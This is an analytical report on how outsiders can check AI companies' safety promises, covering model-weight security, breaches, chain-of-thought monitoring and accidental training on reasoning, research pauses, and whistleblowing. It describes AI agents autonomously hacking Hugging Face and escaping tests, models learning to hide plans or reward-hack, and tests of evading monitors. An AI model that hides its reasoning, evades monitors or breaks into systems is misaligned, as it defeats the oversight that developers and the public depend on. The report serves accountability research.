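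In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework more thoroughly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that the company still commits to ASL-3 security whatever its competitors do. But it now lists RAND's SL4, which would protect against states, only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its roadmap includes goals for better security, which it describes as "not hard commitments". These goals include research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of protection, which the company had launched by April. Anthropic has revised the framework several times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

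Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in place that the company would not follow. They also welcome a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if the cost is comparable. This commitment may rarely apply to security, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that the competitor's protections are better, and competitors have good reason to hide theirs.

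Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. In its 2025 framework, the company recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required dangerous models to meet the company's own "High" security standard, which it described by listing practices such as restricted access and independent audits.

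A company may not have reached the security level that its framework sets as a target. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk had to estimate companies' actual levels because they were "not publicly stated anywhere".

### How much companies disclose

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the only broad comparison of what companies publish about weight security. Three of its 30 yes-or-no indicators concern this promise. A company meets them by documenting its cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights.

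The 16 companies averaged 17 percent on these indicators, and 11 of them scored zero. These results for weight security are the same in the published version of the study, from October 2025, and in another version, but some other figures differ slightly. The average across all eight commitments is 52 percent in the published version and 53 percent in the other.

The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points across the three indicators. Their average of 17 percent means they earned eight, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia, Apple and IBM were among the companies that scored zero, according to Wang and colleagues.

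Like the study's other scores, these measure disclosure, not security. The authors used only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports, so a company with mediocre defences could earn full marks by describing them well. The authors also acknowledge that the promise is a poor fit for some signatories, which largely do not develop models and have few weights of their own to protect.

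The zeros still matter to anyone who wants to rely on the promise, because more than two-thirds of the companies left three simple questions unanswered. Some have published more since then. For example, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in 2026, and the first one has a section on notable security controls. A repeat of the study would include such reports, but it would still rely on what companies write about themselves.

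### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times, which revealed the breach on 4 July 2024. OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

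OpenAI signed the White House commitments three months after telling its staff that someone had broken into the company. The public did not know about the intrusion when OpenAI and other companies promised to protect model weights. The intrusion did not break that promise, which came later and covered weights rather than conversations, but knowing about it would have helped people judge how far to trust the promise.

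Attackers can also steal the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Know-how is harder to secure than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. A company could keep a promise to secure its weights while attackers steal the knowledge it needs to train its next model.

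Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 warning that the company could not protect its weights or its most important research secrets from foreign spies. By his account, a major security incident occurred a few weeks later, and he then sent the memo to board members. He said OpenAI formally warned him for doing so and, when it fired him in April 2024, told him the memo was a major reason.

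OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the intrusion was over before Aschenbrenner arrived, and he remembered the order of events correctly, the incident that followed his memo must have been a different one. OpenAI would then have had two serious incidents within about a year and publicly explained only one. Outsiders can't check this without the memo and the company's incident records. Aschenbrenner had a grievance but also inside knowledge, and OpenAI had an interest in playing down his criticism.

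The five US senators who asked OpenAI about its compute pledge that July also asked how it would prevent foreign adversaries from stealing a model. Their letter, from Senator Schatz's office, cited the newspaper's report and asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity.

### Incidents in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show why it is important to separate stolen weights from other kinds of intrusion.

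In October, outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to break into Anthropic's internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that they found a route through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The researchers reached some data from sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, job offers and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed the access but said it did not extend to source code or model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the route the same day.

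If Anthropic's account is right, either the barrier between its office systems and its models worked, or the researchers never tested it. The public accounts do not establish which, but they show that an AI agent could quickly get past the outer defences of a company that takes security seriously.

The same month, criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI tools and computing infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing records and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into a system. In a second attack, they entered through an outside cloud provider, ran their own program on the company's development machines, and took datasets and other "AI-related data". Fireworks did not report a theft of weights, but "AI-related data"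 is too vague for customers who kept models there to rule one out.

Stolen keys can let someone use a model without permission, but this is a much smaller loss than the theft of its weights because the model stays on the company's machines and the company can cancel the keys, as Fireworks began doing. A more ambitious intruder can collect many of a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. RAND counts this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model. The thief gets an imitation rather than the original, and the company may notice the unusual volume of questions.

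The third incident was an attack by a model rather than the theft of one. In July, OpenAI said that its technology, acting on its own, had hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models (CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). This matters for weight security because companies now give AI agents access to their internal systems. When RAND described insiders in 2024, it had employees in mind, but an AI agent with access to the weights has the same opportunities, and background checks do not work on it.

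None of these was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Given how rarely state attacks become public, this is only mildly reassuring.

### What certificates and tests can show

Companies that cannot describe their defences in detail often point to a certificate. ISO 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security. A certifying body checks that a company identifies its security risks, assigns responsibility for each, chooses measures to reduce them and regularly reviews the results. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned an approach "aligned with" this standard, which is weaker than holding a certificate.

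Suppose a frontier company does hold one, and an outsider wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights.

| Question | What the certificate establishes |
|---|---|
| Does the company manage security risks in an organised way? | Yes, within the part of the company that the certificate covers |
| Does that part include the machines that hold the weights? | Only if the stated scope includes them |
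| Has the company prepared for an attack by a state? | Nothing, because a company may record a risk and accept it |
| Has a skilled team tried to steal the weights? | Nothing, because the certifier mainly reviews records and interviews staff |

The outsider can at least check the scope. A certificate for the company's chatbot business would reveal nothing about its research machines.

A stricter certificate covers more of what RAND calls for, but not all of it. FedRAMP High is the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. RAND lists compliance with it as one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to everything required for SL1 to SL3. A company with this approval might still lack isolated storage for its weights or staff with experience of foreign intelligence agencies. RAND includes another well-known American standard, NIST 800-171, at SL3.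 At SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to what the government gives top secret intelligence.

Attackers can also get in through systems that a certificate doesn't cover. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

A certificate is still useful because a certifier can confirm many of the sound, well-implemented basics that RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed matter at every level. A frontier company that could not get an ordinary certificate would probably be easy to steal from. A certificate is evidence against negligence, but it is almost no evidence that a company could resist an attack by a state.

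Bug bounties provide evidence from people who do not work for the company. RAND places them at SL2. They work best on software that anyone can reach over the internet, and they do not test whether an outsider could bribe an employee or enter a data centre. A spy who found a way to steal the weights would also gain far more by using it than by claiming the reward. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that the software is poor or that the company pays well and attracts many searchers.

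Penetration tests, in which a company hires experts to break in, come closest to showing outsiders whether the weights are secure, but their value depends on the terms. A team with two weeks, no inside access and orders not to target employees can't imitate a state that can spend years on an attack. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, which also tests what a malicious insider could do. For SL4, it also wants repeated attempts to extract the weights.

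A test break-in can prove that a weakness existed but not that the weights are secure, because a failed attempt shows only that one team did not find a way in under those conditions. Companies can also choose which tests to mention. Their disclosures would therefore be most useful if they announced each test in advance, then reported who carried it out, how long the testers had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights. Companies could publish all of this without showing a thief how to repeat the attack.

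Even a good security test can miss everyday habits. A team that spends a month attacking the main servers might never learn that a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop, though the researcher's colleagues would know. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for verifying many kinds of claims about AI development. For weight security, these methods may find problems that no certificate covers.

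## Promises not to pursue a line of research

Unlike promises about compute, staff and security, a promise of research restraint commits a company to not doing something, so an auditor has to look for work that should not exist. The company can promise not to use a certain method, pursue a certain goal or exceed a certain pace.

| Promise | Example | Trace of a breach inside the company | Sign outside |
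|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Not training models on their written reasoning | The code that scores the model, and records of training | Usually none, though the model's reasoning may become less informative |
| Goal | Not building AI that builds better AI | Project plans and the logs of AI agents, spread over many teams | Faster progress or telling job advertisements, both with other possible causes |
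| Pace | Pausing training, or staying behind the leading model | Training schedules and records of chip use | New models, possibly months later |

A company can break a promise about method with a few lines of code that perhaps only one engineer will ever read, but to secretly break a promise to pause, it needs hundreds of employees to keep quiet.

### Training on written reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other AI models to search this text for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks such monitoring would probably have caught its models' attack on Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

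*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why the reasoning a model writes out is informative and what could make it less informative. A model of the standard design passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the last layer can return to the first only through the words the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the text. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do without writing, but training could remove this tendency.

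Reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide its plans because it favours whatever behaviour scores well. Suppose a model writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning and then cheats on a coding test. If the scoring program reads only the final code, hiding the plan would not raise the model's score. If the program also reads the reasoning and takes off points for the plan, the model can raise its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. In both cases the company sees fewer plans to cheat, and it may not be able to tell whether the cheating has stopped.

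Training that scores only a model's answers can still affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Training a model to give more presentable answers may therefore make its reasoning more presentable too.

Korbak and colleagues did not recommend a flat ban. They thought that scoring the reasoning might sometimes make a model much safer, and warned that firm commitments could rule this out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) supports their caution. It reports that models can be trained to write more informative reasoning, though it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training. A promise never to train on reasoning would also forbid this kind of training.

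The companies have mostly described their own training practices rather than promised to keep to them. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reprints a 2024 passage in which OpenAI wrote that, for monitoring to work, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". That December, OpenAI wrote that it avoided "direct optimization pressure", which does not rule out indirect pressure. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, the published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's list of changes says the paragraph was added to clarify that the company had continued "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Google DeepMind publishes measurements of how readable its models' reasoning is, but these are not a promise about how it trains them.

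Readers could reasonably have taken OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements as assurances about the next model. Both companies then found that they had accidentally been doing what the statements seemed to rule out.

### What the accidents show

In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so the December statement may have been true of the model it described.

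Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. When its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that its wording did not contain a hidden code. But in a test where models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8 percent. Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the error.

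Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other such accidents at the company. One was a separate error in training Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training against the chain of thought.

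Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argues that checking 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, 100 of them will include at least one faulty sample 99.98 percent of the time, though the checker must know what to look for to notice it. Redwood guesses that noticing the problem should have taken a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks' work. The smaller error was much harder to find. At one faulty sample in 10,000, a check of 100 has only a 1 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance would require checking about 30,000. Redwood suggests automating the search by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes.

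In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, because OpenAI's models seemed to state bad intentions openly in their reasoning and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to protect that reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. Redwood's researchers know this subject about as well as anyone outside the companies, but they had not detected the error from the models' behaviour or from what they had heard from inside OpenAI.

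OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a model's reasoning is graded during training, and found that this had happened by accident when it ran the system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the AI model that scored the attempts saw the reasoning in at most 1.5 percent of them. OpenAI argued that this probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning hardly changed the scores and a measure of how easy the model was to monitor stayed about the same during the affected training.

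The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news had caused. But the evidence does not rule out a rarer effect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the scoring model marked down only those attempts. They would make up about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to change the average scores, yet the model might learn never to mention the subject. The reviewer put the chance of something like this having happened at perhaps 3 percent.

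That estimate depends heavily on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing the post, but the reviewer still found it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumed that OpenAI would report selectively.

Each company disclosed an embarrassing accident that outsiders had not noticed, which is reassuring about its candour, but the accidents also cast doubt on the companies' competence. Anthropic trained three models with the same fault, which it had no obvious reason to want and which a simple check would have revealed. It wrote that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview showed a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". A company's statement that it has not used a method is weak evidence unless the company also explains how it checked.

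### Keeping the promise and losing its purpose

A company could keep its scoring code away from the reasoning and still end up with a model that outsiders cannot monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Shortly before that, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This saves computing power, but some of the reasoning never becomes text. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report.

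OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of the company's research. It also says that Astra-class models could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. None of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra on its reasoning. But readers who expected the reasoning to stay informative as long as OpenAI avoided such training would still have been disappointed.

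Redwood gives two other ways this can happen. Companies train new models partly on the output of old ones, so a new model can pick up their evasive habits. Training on answers can also affect the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues warned. Redwood thinks either could matter more than the small amount of accidental scoring at OpenAI, and that activists would be mistaken to focus on that one method.

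It may be better for companies to promise a result than to promise not to pursue a line of research. Davies and Bearman propose five measures, including how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitors, and how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. Another is a set of tests for whether the reasoning is honest, such as putting a hint in a question and checking whether the model admits to using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of these measures. Together they have covered all five, but no single company reports them all.

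A poor score would show that the reasoning had become less useful, but it would not prove that a company had used a forbidden method, because the cause could be a new design or inherited habits. Outsiders need the raw reasoning to confirm the scores, but companies often withhold it because a competitor could train a model on it and because it can contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving only qualified outsiders access to the reasoning, along with enough detail about the model's design to show whether it still needs to write its reasoning down.

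These measures also have limits. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) objected that "detection is not prevention". OpenAI released Astra after reporting its decline, so publishing a bad score does not stop a company from releasing a model.

### AI that builds better AI

Some people want companies to promise not to build AI that improves AI, or governments to forbid it. They fear that each generation of models would build the next one faster than people could check it. Either would be difficult because AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was using Mythos Preview widely in research, model training and security work, both with and without frequent human involvement. By August, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

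A promise would have to draw a line somewhere in this work:

| Possible line | Are companies already over it? | How a company could stay just inside it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write code used to train AI | Yes | It would have to give up most of its current way of working |
| AI may not produce or score training data | Yes | Call the AI's output a draft and have a person accept it |
| AI may not choose which experiments to run | Probably, for some projects | Have a person approve long lists of experiments unread |
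| AI may not speed up research by more than a set amount | Depends on how they measure it | Choose a flattering estimate of the speed without AI |

The last line comes closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to measure. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments to run, and 30 to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI writes all the code ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. If AI also does the deciding and interpreting ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days, or about 2.7 times as fast. AI writes all the code in both cases, so a promise to limit its share of the code would not capture the most important change, which is AI also doing the deciding and interpreting.

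Even the company would struggle to establish the 2.7 figure, because nobody repeats a project without AI to see how long it would have taken. METR needed internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

A ban would also prohibit work that many of its supporters want. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, planned to build an automated safety researcher. A system that can design experiments to test whether models lie can probably also design experiments to make them more capable. Exempting safety research would bring back the disputes over what counts as safety, which earlier concerned how a chip is used and would now concern an agent's purpose.

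A breach of a promise not to pursue AI self-improvement would be hard to recognise even inside the company, because there might never be a project by that name. One team might let an AI agent fix failed training runs overnight, another might let agents propose the next day's runs, and a third might stop reading the proposals because they are usually good. Each change would save a little time, and no single employee would decide to break the promise. An auditor could detect this by tracing which jobs agents start and counting how often people change or reject what agents propose. A company could make such a promise specific by committing to a minimum level of human review of those proposals.

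Outsiders would see only that better models were arriving sooner, which could also follow from more chips, more staff or a good idea.

### OpenAI's charter

The oldest well-known promise about pace is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

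Outsiders would notice if OpenAI kept this promise, because it would stop releasing rival products and start working with a competitor. But they cannot tell when the promise applies, because that depends on a forecast about another company's unreleased work and on OpenAI's own judgment of whether that company shares its values. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker, in a passage that thezvi quotes, suggested that by the charter's standard this was arguably the moment to cooperate. OpenAI kept competing, and it could say without contradicting the charter that no suitable project was ahead of it.

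OpenAI's public charter included a clause on assisting a rival, but the contract with Microsoft that reportedly conflicted with the charter was not public. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment. His top demand was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

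Amodei told the magazine that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". That seems too strong if the provision let Microsoft block only mergers, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging. Amodei is also now one of Altman's main competitors. But a merger was probably the most credible way to keep the promise, and Microsoft had little reason to let a company it was funding join a competitor. People who relied on the charter after 2019 had no way to know that Microsoft could partly veto this promise.

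### Anthropic and the frontier

Some people in AI safety circles understood from Anthropic's early leaders that the company would stay near the frontier without advancing it. A public dispute over this began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version outperformed rivals' models on common tests. Some critics felt that the company had broken a promise, while others replied that it had never made one.

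Without an agreed text, nobody can settle who was right. "Push the frontier" could mean training the most capable model, releasing it, or publishing methods that help others catch up. Outsiders can check only whether a company has released or published something. Mythos Preview was much more capable than any model Anthropic had released before. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to a small set of customers but did not release it generally. That decision was restraint if the promise was about releases, but it was irrelevant if the promise was about what Anthropic built.

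Anthropic put a different promise in writing in September 2023, when it published its first safety framework. It committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

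The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. The old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed it openly, so this was not a breach.

Outsiders would have had much more trouble checking whether Anthropic kept the old promise. Its own staff ran most of the tests that would have triggered a pause, and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Such a promise also gives those staff a reason to understate the risks. In the April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it needed to speed up its work on reducing risks. That is easier to write when it cannot oblige the company to stop training. Removing the promise may have made Anthropic's reports more candid but reduced their effect on what the company does.

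### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI announced a pause in some reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after that.

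The pause was narrower than many headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, along with other research and product work. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model at the highest level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company said only that Astra might have reached that level, and it would judge for itself which safeguards were adequate, so outsiders could not tell whether the promise applied or whether OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it had started, gave no start date, and did not name the run it was holding back or say exactly what evidence would let it resume. Chips that stop training one model can train a smaller one or serve customers,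 so even measuring the electricity use at OpenAI's data centres might not have revealed the pause.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports doubts raised online about OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training. Some people asked what evidence users could see that the security work was complete. Others suspected that companies might start using "paused for safety" to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. The article adds that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, which gave the company a reason to want a good explanation for any delay.

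The same facts can also support the view that the pause was real, and it probably was. A company under pressure from investors has more to lose by delaying its next models, and OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered all its training runs that used tools, which would be an unusual admission in an advertisement. How much the pause slowed OpenAI is unknown, and the only public account is the company's own.

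Competitors did not follow. Constantin reported that Anthropic, which six months earlier had given up its promise to pause alone, said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI may have gone further in September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) dates a wider halt, including testing and the use of tools, to 20 September, but it is an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge and so is weak evidence for the details.

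### A forbidden experiment on 1 percent of compute

Suppose a company has promised not to train models on their reasoning. A team of eight does it anyway, because they think it will make models better at long tasks. They use 1 percent of the company's compute and register the work as a safety evaluation.

One percent of an AI company's compute budget can be a large sum. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and one percent of that is $500 million. Two months of spending at that rate would cover the $78 million that RAND cited as the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

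The engineers who run the data centre could notice first, because an evaluation runs a model and records the results, while a training job also changes the weights and saves new versions. But they handle a huge number of jobs and have little reason to question one with a sensible name. The finance department is even less likely to notice. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a company today, 7 percent of compute is idle, so a missing 1 percent would not stand out.

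An automatic scan like OpenAI's would catch the team if it used the company's standard training system. But OpenAI built its scan to find accidents, and a team that wanted to avoid it could write its own scoring program. The monitors that OpenAI described in August would probably not help either, because they look for AI models that steal data or break into systems, and here the model is doing what its developers told it to do.

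The real safety researchers are much better placed to notice the disguised experiment. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research outside capabilities gets 4 percent of the company's compute, so the experiment would take up a quarter of that category. Safety researchers who are short of chips would want to know who is running such a large project in their category.

The label would be a poor choice for the same reason if the company published the reports Dean and Larsen propose. A random sample of 30 project descriptions, weighted by compute, would have a 99.98 percent chance of including a project that uses a quarter of the category's compute. The team would do better to call the work capabilities research, which the sample does not cover. Even if the project were sampled, readers would see only the team's own description. To check it, an auditor would have to open the job's records and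 ask why an evaluation had saved new weights.

The team could reasonably answer that researchers sometimes train models on their reasoning to learn when models start to hide their thoughts. OpenAI cited several such experiments in defence of its accident. A sensible promise would allow them, so the forbidden experiment and the permitted one could use the same code. The experiment is research if the company keeps the trained model and its output away from any model it releases, but the company breaks the promise if it uses them to train its next product. An auditor could check this only from records that trace each released model back to the models and data that went into it.

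Outsiders would see nothing while the experiment ran. If the method later went into a product, users might find its reasoning a little less open, but that could have several innocent explanations. The eight team members would know what they had done, and their manager and a colleague who had helped with the code might know too. Outsiders would most likely learn of the experiment from one of these people.

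## How broken promises have become public

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about uncheckable promises from current and former employees. Some resigned publicly, some talked to reporters anonymously, and a few complained to regulators. Lawsuits and letters from legislators have revealed a little more, and companies have sometimes reported their own mistakes. The main cases took between eight weeks and almost seven years to become public.

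| Promise | What came out | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: help a rival that is close to AGI | Microsoft could block a merger | Dario Amodei, in the New Yorker | Almost seven years after the 2019 deal |
| A fifth of OpenAI's compute for superintelligence alignment | The team got far less | Jan Leike's posts, then anonymous sources in Fortune | About ten months after the pledge |
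| The same pledge | The team got 1 to 2 percent | Four insiders, in the New Yorker | Almost three years after the pledge |
| Test models before release | OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o | Employees, in the Washington Post | Two months after the launch |
| Keep training away from models' reasoning | Scoring programs had seen the reasoning | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports | Unknown, because training dates are private |
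| OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous models | AI agents escaped from tests and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's admission, after news of the hack | Eight weeks after the first escape |

Some of these cases may not be breaches. Senator Charles Grassley (2024), in a letter to Sam Altman, cited the Washington Post's report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's own launch date. But the White House commitment on testing sets no minimum time, so OpenAI could have rushed the tests and still kept the commitment.

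The delays also understate how long exposure takes, because the table can include only cases that have surfaced. A promise that a company broke in 2023 and has hidden ever since would have one of the longest delays, but nobody could list it.

### Resignations

A researcher who resigns in protest gives up a salary and often shares in the company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X in September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owned shares.

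Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would come under pressure to skip steps in its oversight. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular promise.

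Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was not speaking for the company. Their posts are good evidence of what Anthropic's safety staff believe, but contain almost nothing about whether the company keeps its promises.

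David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and should run like nuclear plants. He said OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach whose failures become more dangerous as models improve.

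Few people are better placed than Robinson to say whether OpenAI's safety reports match its testing. But the complaint that reached the press was about culture, and he said the problem was not a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Nobody outside the company can check the complaint or the reply, because neither mentions anything specific, such as a test, a date or a number of chips.

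Public resignations can mislead people who treat them as evidence of a broken promise, because an employee who has lost faith in the whole industry and one who has seen a specific breach can publish very similar letters. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, published a farewell letter so general that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* described it as expressing deep concern for "something". Someone who still has a duty of confidentiality may have to write that way.

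Leike's resignation was more useful because he named a problem that reporters could investigate, a shortage of compute. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the resignation on 17 May 2024 in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Four days later, Kahn had found six people who described the shortage in detail.

### Anonymous sources

An employee who talks to a reporter anonymously risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, but only if the company finds out. The reporter and the publication risk their reputations. Sources who feel protected can give details that people who resign publicly usually leave out. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's vice president of research, told the Superalignment team that its requests for extra chips had been denied, and that Mira Murati was among those who decided. An auditor could look for the requests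 and the replies.

Readers cannot judge an anonymous source's motives, or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. Compilations make this overlap even harder to detect. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", which they called the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about the company. Nolan noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) that the press had already published much of its contents. The collection is convenient, but readers who treat it as new evidence will count much of the same evidence twice.

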